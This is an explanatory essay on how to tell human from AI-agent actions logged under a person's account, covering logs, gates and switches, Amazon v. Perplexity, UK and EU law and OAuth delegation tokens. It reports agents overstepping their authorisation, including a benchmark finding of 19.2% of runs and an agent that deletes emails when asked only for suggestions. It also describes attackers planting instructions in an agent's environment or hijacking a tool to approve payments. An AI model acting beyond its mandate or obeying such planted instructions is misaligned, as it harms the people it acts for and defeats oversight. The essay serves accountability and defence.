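# Telling human actions from AI actions when a person is nominally in the loop

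## Four questions behind an action logged under a person's name

When someone signs in and approves a payment or deletes a file, the system records the account name and the time. People have always shared passwords and run scripts, but for decades the account name was a fair guide to who had acted. It is less reliable now that AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in software, can act through a person's account. A person can also stay at the keyboard and submit whatever a model proposes. In both cases, the record contains a person's name but doesn't establish who acted or who decided.

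Consider this line, invented for illustration, from the log of a company's purchasing system:

> alice approved purchase order 4471, 02:14

A log is a time-ordered list of events that a system writes as they happen. Alice logs in to the purchasing system with a credential, which is anything the system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password, key, or access token. The system then opens a session and gives her browser a token. The browser sends this token with every request, and until the session ends, the system treats each request as hers without asking her to log in again. So "alice" in the log means that a request arrived in a session that somebody or something opened with Alice's credential. Any person or program able to use that browser or token could have sent it.

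*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that can decide autonomously and act, with limited human supervision, towards complex goals. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies in five countries, lists an agent's parts, including a model that picks the actions, tools for carrying them out and the privileges to use those tools. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, in this case Alice.

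At least five histories could have ended in the same log line:

- Alice read the order, checked it against the budget and approved it on her own.
- Alice asked a language model whether the price was reasonable, read the answer and then decided.
- A model had prepared the approval, and Alice clicked "approve" without reading it.
- An agent approved the order through Alice's login. Weeks earlier she had told it to approve routine restocking orders below a set amount.
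- An agent approved the order through Alice's login. She had asked it to summarise the pending orders, and nobody had told it to approve any.

The action logged at 02:14 may not have happened in the middle of the night. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards for US federal agencies, allows system clocks to record Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and 02:14 UTC is 9:14 on a winter evening in New York. The catalogue also lists what a log entry should establish: the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and the identities involved. Alice's entry doesn't include the place or the source.

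A more detailed log entry would help only up to a point. For non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that someone cannot later deny an action, NIST requires proof that "an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed it. One of the examples is approving a procurement request. An organisation could meet that requirement in full and still not know whether Alice or her agent approved the order.

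### What each question separates

Whether Alice "did it" breaks down into four questions. Did a person or a program produce the input? Whose authority did the credential carry? Who authorised this particular action? Whose judgement determined it?

| What happened | What produced the input | Whose authority the credential carried | Who authorised order 4471 | Whose judgement settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
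| Alice decided alone | A hand | Alice's | Alice | Alice's |
| Alice decided after a model's advice | A hand | Alice's | Alice | Alice's, with some influence from the model |
| Alice clicked without reading | A hand | Alice's | Alice, formally | The model's |
| The agent followed a standing instruction | A program | Alice's | Alice, in advance, as one of a class of orders | Alice's for the limits, the model's within them |
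| The agent had no instruction to approve | A program | Alice's | Nobody | The model's |

Of the four questions, the log line records the answer to only one, which credential was used, and that answer is the same in all five histories. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes the same problem in requests between programs, where systems often log an agent's call on a user's behalf exactly as they would log the user's own. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, says it has quickly become common for people to give agents their personal and work credentials. Ganesan (2026) points out in *Agent Authenticator* that coding agents inherit whatever keys and tokens are in the developer's environment, and that anyone who holds such a secret can use it from any machine. A thief's use of a stolen credential would therefore be a sixth history with the same log line.

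Still, the credential matters because it limits what an action can do. Order 4471 went through because Alice's account may approve orders of that size. The credential also distinguishes delegation, where an agent signs in with a credential that names both itself and its principal, from impersonation, where the agent uses Alice's own credential and the purchasing system records only her. It is impersonation even if Alice gave the agent her password.

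Knowing whether a person or a program produced the input splits the list into three histories in which Alice was at the keyboard and two in which she wasn't. It doesn't show which approvals were proper. The agent with a standing instruction may have done just what Alice wanted, and Alice may have approved something herself without reading it.

Ordinary logs rarely establish even this much. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), who work for a vendor of software that governs agents, write that an agent's action under a person's credential is indistinguishable from that person's action in every downstream log. "Every" is a little strong, since a log on Alice's laptop might record which process made the request. But the purchasing system sees only the request it receives, and an agent clicking through Alice's browser can send the same request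 she would have sent by clicking herself.

Authority and authorisation are easy to confuse. Alice's credential carried the authority to approve order 4471 in all five histories, but in one of them nobody had authorised the agent to use it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. Emily asks her agent to suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. The deleted emails are promotions and she loses nothing of value, but she asked only for suggestions.

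To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. More reasoning effort barely changed the rate. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions planted in their environment (17.6%), so an unauthorised approval doesn't necessarily mean an attacker was involved. These figures don't give the rate in everyday use, because the tasks are based on known failures, each puts some pressure on the agent, and the test environment deliberately makes the forbidden action possible. Still, it is plausible that an agent asked to summarise orders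 would go on to approve one.

Giving the agent its own identity would not by itself show who authorised what. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to approve payments. The attacker's actions run under the agent's trusted identity, so the logs look legitimate and detection is delayed.

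*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for authenticated calls that nobody can trace to a task a human authorised. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public, among other questions, how to bind an agent's actions back to human authorisation. The project page at NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"). It has a summary of the replies and lists the project as still soliciting comments.

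An order placed under a standing instruction is neither clearly authorised nor clearly unauthorised, because Alice approved that kind of order but never saw order 4471. Ganesan proposes a design, not yet fully built, in which every signed request carries two markers. One shows whether an agent acted within a mandate that a human signed, and the other shows whether a human approved the specific action. An investigator could then tell whether Alice approved order 4471 itself or only the standing instruction, but not how carefully she considered her approval.

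Only the question about judgement separates those two, and its answer depends on what Alice was thinking, which a log does not record. Relaying means approving or passing on a model's output without forming a judgement that could have changed it. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for decisions with much higher stakes than a purchase order. People at the leading AI companies still make the major go/no-go decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, want those companies to disclose how they ensure that the people signing off form their own judgement and do not rubber-stamp what agents propose.

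Many cases fall between relaying and deciding alone. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a study of AI-assisted work, recorded separately who proposed an option and who selected it. For choices of method or parameters, the most common pattern was that the AI proposed and a human selected, at 55.4% of decisions. Humans made the final choice in 85.5% of such decisions overall, which suggests that heavy users of AI usually keep the final choice for themselves. But the 85.5% figure doesn't distinguish an hour spent weighing alternatives from a quick yes to the top suggestion.

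For cases in the middle ground, Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, ask whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement by independent means. Alice, who used a model to check a price, could have phoned two other suppliers. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay has no such alternative. The test concerns only what was possible, though, and Alice may never have considered phoning anyone.

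### Gates and switches

Organisations often respond to worries about automated decisions by assuring people that there is a human in the loop. Baum and Laux define the phrase by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if a decision process, such as approving purchase orders, cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override one. They call the first person a gate and the second a switch.

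One setting in the purchasing system determines whether Alice is a gate or a switch. She is a gate if order 4471 waits until she approves it, and a switch if the order goes out at 02:14 unless she has objected by then. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind between these two arrangements, whereas an older scale of automation levels puts them on neighbouring steps, as if the machine merely had slightly more authority in the second. If Alice sleeps through the night, the order stays put under the approval rule but goes out under the veto rule.

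On the causal definition, a person who approves everything is still in the loop. Baum and Laux count an endorsement as a gate, "however routine", if the decision needs it to take effect. A model may have filled in every field of the approval, but the order has no effect until Alice clicks. Suppose she approved four hundred orders this month without opening any. None would have gone out if she had been on holiday, so she was in the loop for all four hundred.

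Alice is a gate if order 4471 would not have gone through had she done nothing. An auditor can often establish this from the system's settings, but it doesn't show that she considered the order, because she could have clicked without reading. Whether she judged it depends on what she would have done if it had been wrong, such as a duplicate or ten times the usual price. Evidence of that has to come from elsewhere, for instance from tests that slip wrong recommendations in among real ones.

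Routine approval gates will probably become less effective over time. NIST warns that agents that ask for permission too often condition people to click "allow" reflexively to keep the work moving. The approvals then undermine the accountability they were meant to provide.

The two histories in which an agent used Alice's login are harder to classify. Company policy may require Alice to approve every order, and the purchasing system may enforce this by requiring a click from her account. When an agent supplies that click, the order takes effect without Alice contributing anything at the time. Under the causal definition, nobody is in the loop for such an order, regardless of the written policy.

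One could reply that Alice's standing instruction was itself a necessary contribution. Baum and Laux treat such limits as "anticipatory" involvement on the loop, so long as the person can inspect how the process behaves and revise the limits. The instruction shapes which orders can go through but doesn't decide any single order. Baum and Laux accept that the classification depends on where the process is taken to begin and end. Alice may be in the loop for writing the purchasing rules and on the loop for the orders that follow.

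Timing also matters for the switch. If Alice finds order 4471 in the log the next morning, she can tighten the instruction for later orders, but she can stop this one only if it has not yet taken effect. If the company holds the night's orders until after a morning review, she can still stop it. A manager who reads through such a batch and cancels two orders a week is a switch, and exercises more judgement than a colleague who must click to approve each order and always does. On Baum and Laux's account, oversight in the legal sense requires someone who is prepared to monitor the process and in a position to intervene, and a person who rubber-stamps every decision does not become an overseer merely because the process would halt without the stamp.

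## What courts and regulators require to be shown

Whether Alice's log entry is good enough depends on which law someone later applies to it. In an American lawsuit over computer intrusion, a judge may have to decide which person entered the system. A British data protection case can depend on whether anyone took a meaningful part in a decision. In an EU case, the decision may turn out to have been made earlier, in another company's software. A record that settles one of these disputes can be useless in another. An organisation needs to know which standard applies before it designs its records, because if a system doesn't store what a reviewer had on screen, nobody can reliably reconstruct it a year later.

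### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026 a US appeals court ruled on who "accesses" a website when an AI agent shops there through a customer's account. *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), an analysis of the decision by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the question new.

Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can find or buy products on Amazon when a logged-in customer tells it to. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent can identify itself through its user-agent string, a short text that a browser sends with each request, naming the software. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant this way.

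Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store, and repeated this after the launch. In a letter quoted in IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon demanded that Perplexity "stop disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser". Amazon alleged that it could not distinguish Comet's activity from a human customer's. If so, Comet was impersonating customers on a commercial scale, with their consent, by using valid logins and appearing to be an ordinary browser.

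Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart, the CDAFA. To win under the CFAA, a company in Amazon's position must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and obtained information. It must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

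On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the order barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose, and required it to destroy the Amazon data that its agents had obtained. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused the order the following week, on the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

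Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision about a rival social network that used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. The Ninth Circuit held that the rival needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. On that reasoning, a customer's consent was not enough for Perplexity once Amazon had refused permission.

McCarthy (2026), in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, called Chesney's ruling "a shockingly poor effort" because it never considered what an agent is. A court could treat the Assistant as a browser or as a human helper with borrowed credentials, and the ruling discussed neither possibility. McCarthy also thought the comparison with Power Ventures was weak. That company had imported Facebook users' information into a competing service and used their networks to market itself, whereas Comet's users were still just shopping on Amazon.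 McCarthy conceded that platforms have real interests in account security and in knowing when software is using a customer's account.

IAPP raised a different objection, based on the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database for payment, against his department's policy. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to run such searches and had broken only a rule about their purpose. On this view, an agent's failure to identify itself breaches Amazon's terms but is not hacking.

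#### The appeal and the software's design

On 4 August 2026 three judges vacated the injunction. They held that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all, because the user had done so with the Assistant's help. Their reasoning depended on the path that information takes:

1. The user asks the Assistant for something on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser is showing on the user's computer.
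3. It sends the screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser on the user's computer sends the resulting requests to Amazon.

According to this account, Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address and card details at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers controlled where the Assistant went, so the Assistant's actions should count as Perplexity's. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) sets out both arguments. The judges said the clearest explanation of the system came from EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity's position.

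Judge Milan Smith's opinion relies on the wording of the statute. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Under the statute, then, only Perplexity or the user could be the one accessing Amazon's servers. In *Van Buren* the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or a part of one. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but the judges held that this alone was not entering Amazon's servers.

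They also observed that the court in *Power Ventures* had assumed access and focused on authorisation. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a district court had found that a browser extension did not access Meta's servers when it passively collected data already sent to the user. The Assistant does more than that extension did, but here too the company's own servers had no direct contact with the platform's.

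Courts read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly, so any remaining doubt favoured Perplexity. The judges worried that Amazon's reading "could expose users themselves to criminal liability" for helping Perplexity gain access. The claim under California's CDAFA failed for the same reason as the federal one. The CDAFA defines access more broadly, but the judges still asked who had accessed the system or caused the access. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm unconvincing. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that they considered a worse shopping experience an abstract injury, one for which customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen.

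Chesney mainly considered whether Amazon had authorised Perplexity. The appeal judges stopped at the earlier question of who had entered the system, so they never reached authorisation. Neither ruling required a finding on who had chosen the product. A customer who picked every item and one who let the Assistant choose would both have "accessed" Amazon.

By the same reasoning, if an agent on Alice's laptop clicked "approve" in her browser at her direction, Alice would be the person who accessed the purchasing system. That would not establish that she had considered order 4471. It is also unclear how the reasoning applies to the agent she had asked only for a summary, because the assistant in the case before the judges was doing what users had asked.

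#### What remains open

The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They limited their holding to access under the CFAA, for this product, on the evidence so far, as quoted by McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. They did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, they judged only Amazon's likelihood of success and sent the case back to the lower court.

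A different design could produce a different answer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* suggests that an AI company might be the one accessing a site if it had greater control over the agent or if its servers contacted the site's directly. Many agents already work in the second way. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, carries out tasks on its own virtual computer. A customer could give two agents the same instruction and get the same purchase from Amazon, yet the law might treat the customer as having accessed the site in one case and the AI company in the other.

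Wu (2026) argues in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that an agent's architecture is not a durable test of authorization. Wu would ask whom the agent was acting for. An agent that follows its user's directions would be presumed to have the user's permission, wherever its software runs. A platform could rebut the presumption by showing that the AI company had used the session for its own ends, such as a commercial project the user had never requested.

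Wu's test is closer to what most people mean when they ask who was behind an action, but it needs evidence that the platform doesn't have. Amazon sees the requests but not the instruction that led to them. Wu accepts this and answers that a platform can examine the requests on its own servers and obtain the rest through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over documents. That works only if somebody kept the instruction. The test also misses agents that exceed their user's instructions without serving their maker's interests, because its presumption covers agents that follow directions and its exception covers companies that pursue their own interests. Emily's agent did this in the example from Zhang and colleagues, when it deleted emails after she had asked only for suggestions.

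Contract law is less affected. The judges said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. If the user is the one who enters the site, the user may also be the one who breaks those terms. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's customers and says ordinary browsing could expose people to legal liability. So far the risk seems theoretical. Amazon's terms allow it to close the accounts of customers who send in agents, but Wu found nothing in the record suggesting it had done so to anyone using the Assistant.

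On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents enter secure systems (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026). The court denied the petition on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

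Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon says Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The August ruling rests on a description of how the software communicates, so server logs could matter more than any argument about what an agent is as the case continues.

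That same weekend Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Muse users saw a notice that continued access by an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon made the familiar complaints that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them. Constantin notes that both of Amazon's moves rely on contract law, not hacking law. Whether a person or a program produced the input matters a good deal in a contract dispute, although the appeal judges were able to treat it as a detail.

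### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

British data protection law protects people affected by decisions, such as job or loan applicants. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human ..." in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics or predict their behaviour.

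The test matters for significant decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly serious effect on someone. If such a decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person about it, let them give their side, and provide a way to contest it and have a human intervene. The limits are tighter when the decision draws on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. These rules don't apply if a person was involved in the decision, so an organisation has a reason to claim that one was. Alice's purchase order would normally fall outside the rules anyway, because it isn't a significant decision about an individual.

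In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on what makes human involvement in a decision meaningful. Under the draft, the reviewer must be trained, consider the relevant factors in the case before the decision takes effect, and have the power to change the outcome. The organisation must arrange this for every decision it describes as having human involvement, so spot checks are not enough, and it must keep records.

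The condition on timing rules out a common arrangement in which a lender's software refuses applications immediately and an employee reviews any refusal that a customer disputes. The review may satisfy the duty to offer human intervention, but it comes too late to make the original refusal a human decision. Spot checks are similarly inadequate, because if a manager reviews one refusal in twenty, however carefully, no human has been involved in the other nineteen.

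Someone who must click before anything happens, a "gate" in Baum and Laux's terms, doesn't automatically pass either, because the click isn't evidence that they were trained or considered the relevant factors. A reviewer's power to change the outcome also depends partly on working conditions. A reviewer with an "override" button may hesitate to use it if a manager demands a written justification each time.

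In recruitment, a tool's label is weak evidence of who makes the decisions. The ICO found that some recruiters described their tools as decision support when the tools were, in practice, making decisions about candidates. This can happen without bad faith. If software ranks a thousand applications and a recruiter carefully reads the top fifty, the recruiter has exercised judgement about those fifty and might honestly say that a human makes every hiring decision. But the software rejected the other 950 applicants without anyone reviewing its ranking. To show meaningful human involvement in their cases, the employer would need evidence about the rejections; a record of careful interviews would not help.

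An organisation can easily collect evidence that most of the conditions were met. Timestamps can show that the review came first, system permissions can show that the reviewer was able to change the result, and staff files can show that training took place. It is harder to prove that the reviewer considered the relevant factors. A system can store what it displayed and the reasons the reviewer gave, but the reviewer may have copied those reasons from the model's output.

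### Scores and logs in European Union law

Under EU law, the person who signs a decision may not be the one who made it. The leading case is *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and its general method but withheld the weight given to each factor, which it called a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions because the lenders decided whom to lend to.

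Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a person's credit score was itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost every instance.

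The judges treated SCHUFA's score as a decision so that SCHUFA, which knew how it had arrived at the score, would have to explain it to the applicant. If the lender alone had made a decision, only the lender would have had to explain it, and the lender didn't know how the score was produced.

A loan officer's name on the refusal therefore doesn't prove that the officer made the decision. That depends on how strongly the officer relied on the score, which is rarely clear from a single file. An investigator would compare many files and count how often officers lent to people with low scores or refused people with high ones. Even if the decisions almost always matched the scores, the officers might have checked each case and found the scores sound, or they might never have checked. The ruling concerned credit scores, but its reasoning could extend to a supplier whose software ranks job applicants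 or tenants for somebody else.

The GDPR gives rights to the people affected by a decision, while the EU's AI Act places duties on the companies that build and use AI systems. The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that approves orders for office supplies would probably fall outside that category. Some systems that only perform a preparatory task for a human assessment can also fall outside it, but a system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption. Ranking job applicants involves profiling them, so a company would gain little by calling its ranking software preparatory.

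Three articles of the Act bear on who decided:

- **Article 12** requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that others can trace how they operated.
- **Article 14** requires developers to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-trust it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
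- **Article 26** requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

Most of these rules concern what an overseer is able to do, so a company could meet the design requirements in Article 14 with an override function that nobody ever used. The logs in Article 12 are mainly for tracing the system's behaviour, and for most high-risk uses the Act doesn't require them to identify the human reviewer or show what that person looked at. An employer may need to keep the logs for only six months, so if a rejected applicant complains after a year, the employer may have lawfully deleted them.

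The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control, and the system's logs must identify them. The logs still wouldn't show how closely either person looked at the face.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had entered into force. The delay does not affect the GDPR, so the *SCHUFA* ruling already applies to lenders and credit agencies whose AI Act duties have not yet begun.

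### Matching the evidence to the rule

| Rule | Question to answer | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA and CDAFA, as the Ninth Circuit applied them in August 2026 | Which person or company entered the computer system? | Network records showing whose machine contacted the site; records of the AI company's control over the agent |
| A website's terms of service | Did a customer use an agent that the terms forbid, or one that failed to identify itself? | The terms the customer accepted; user-agent strings; records from the customer's device |
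| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Did a person take a meaningful part in this significant decision? | For each case, the time of review, what the reviewer saw and the reasons given; proof of training and of power to change the result |
| EU GDPR, Article 22, after *SCHUFA* | Did the person who signed draw strongly on an automated score? | Outcomes compared with scores across many cases; the lender's instructions to staff; files showing what else they considered |
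| AI Act, Articles 12 and 26, on logs | Can an investigator trace what the system did? | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, on oversight | Could a competent person understand, override and stop the system, and who had that job? | Design documents and tests of the controls; named overseers with records of their training and authority |

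## Giving an agent an identity separate from its user's

Several of these legal questions would be easier to answer if the log showed whether Alice or her agent had acted, which it can't do while the agent signs in as Alice. Engineers can give the agent its own identity. The main standard for doing so is several years older than today's agents, and it works well for a single agent inside one company but less well once agents hand tasks to one another.

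### How an agent drops out of the log

Suppose a developer keeps an access key for the company's cloud account on a laptop, so that programs there can use the account without asking for a password each time. A coding assistant can then act as the developer in four steps:

1. The developer starts the assistant, which can read the same key.
2. The assistant decides to delete some stored files and signs the request with the key.
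3. The cloud provider checks the signature, looks up the key's owner and confirms that the owner may delete those files.
4. The provider deletes them and logs the owner's name.

The provider verified that the key was genuine, but no step checked who or what was using it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes this as normal for assistants that run on a developer's machine, such as Claude Code and Kiro. Developers often let these assistants use administrator credentials. Companies grant people such broad permissions on the assumption that a person will think before deleting anything, but an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds.

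The same thing happens without a key when an agent uses a person's browser session. If an agent clicks "approve" while Alice is logged in, the browser attaches her session token to the request, just as it does when she clicks. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, says it is nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's. Because the agent works through the screen, it also bypasses the controls that companies place on connections between programs.

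Web Bot Auth is a proposed remedy in which an agent adds a cryptographic signature to each web request. A website can then verify which company's agent is visiting, which it can't do from a user-agent string alone. But an agent that doesn't sign its requests still looks like a person, and a signature wouldn't show what the user had asked the agent to do.

### A token with two names

Most of these designs build on the standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), which defines both impersonation and delegation. A delegation token names both the user and the program, while an impersonation token names only the user, even if it restricts the program to certain tasks or a single use.

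OAuth is a widely used framework that lets applications act for people without holding their passwords. An authorization server, often part of a company's login system, issues tokens that applications present instead. In a token exchange, a program trades one token for another that suits the next system. For Alice's purchasing agent, it could go like this:

1. Alice signs in, and the login system issues a token that identifies her.
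2. The agent sends that token back to the login system, along with a second token that proves the agent's own identity.
3. The login system checks both tokens and its policy on whether this agent may act for Alice.
4. It issues a new, short-lived token for the purchasing system, naming both of them.
5. The agent presents the new token when it approves order 4471.

An invented example of the new token, slightly shortened, might read:

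```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://purchasing.example.com",
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent-7" },
  "scope": "orders:approve",
  "exp": 1768184400
}
```

The "sub" entry, short for subject, identifies the person whose authority the agent is using. The "act" entry, short for actor, identifies the agent. The other entries give the system that issued the token, the system it is for, what it permits and when it expires, here 02:20 UTC on 12 January 2026. The login system signs the whole token, so the agent can't remove its own name without invalidating the signature. The purchasing system can now write a better log line:

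> alice approved purchase order 4471 via purchasing-agent-7, 02:14

This depends on several choices by the people who run the systems. If the agent sends only Alice's token in step 2, delegation is impossible under Jones's standard, and the new token names only Alice. If the agent sends both tokens, the login system's policy determines whether the new token contains both names. The purchasing system must also read the "act" entry. An older system that reads only "sub" could accept the same token and log "alice approved purchase order 4471", as before.

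An "act" entry also doesn't prove that the actor was an AI, since the actor in one of Jones's examples is an administrator. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a field that would classify the actor, with "ai_agent" as one possible value. The proposal would also require each actor entry to include the naming system for the actor's identifier, because two companies could each have a purchasing-agent-7. McGuinness warns against the common shortcut of inferring the agent from the application that requested the token, because one registered application may serve many agents. The proposal is a draft, and this version expired on 1 November 2026.

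The "scope" entry could have prevented one of the five histories behind Alice's log line. If she had asked her agent only to summarise the pending orders, the login system could have issued a token limited to reading them, and the purchasing system would then have refused the approval. With a broader token, the approval would have gone through, and the log line would have looked the same as one from an agent following a standing instruction.

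*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a large company that already uses this arrangement. Its teams had built dozens of servers to connect models to internal tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that specifies how a model calls a tool but leaves each team to decide who may call it. Some servers had no login, others shared one key among all callers, and each kept its own kind of log. The company put a single gateway in front of them and used token exchange to record both the user and the agent. When security reviewers asked what every agent had done for every user in the past month, the company could answer with one query of the gateway's log. Kumar and colleagues report that the cryptography was mature and that the hard part was getting every team to use the gateway.

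### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose purchasing-agent-7 passes the order to a second agent that specialises in approvals. The second agent exchanges the token again, and the login system nests one "act" entry inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "approval-agent-2",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent-7" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the request, and earlier actors sit further inside. The purchasing system could log the whole chain:

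> alice approved purchase order 4471 via approval-agent-2, at the request of purchasing-agent-7, 02:14

The inner name is weaker evidence than the outer one. Jones's standard calls earlier actors "informational only" and forbids systems from using them to decide whether to allow a request. McGuinness adds that copying an earlier actor's name into a new token doesn't mean the login system has independently authenticated that actor. An investigator who wants to know how the second agent got the task must therefore rely on the inner name, which may never have been checked.

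The chain also breaks if the second agent signs in with its own credential instead of exchanging the token. The log then shows approval-agent-2 but not Alice. On AWS's platform for running agents, for example, agents that message one another each operate under an independent role. AWS's guidance page *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* advises customers to pass an identifier with each message so that they can later reconstruct which agent called which. If an agent in the middle drops the identifier, the investigator has to match the records from before and after that point by time and content.

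According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the standards, no production-ready standard traces such a chain back to the person in a way that every system along it can verify. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, draft, June 2026) identifies the same gap and offers six ways to fill it, which differ partly in how much of the chain each system can see. *HDP* (2026) proposes a separate record that travels with the task. Each participant adds an entry and cannot delete earlier ones, and a recipient can verify the entire history without contacting a login server.

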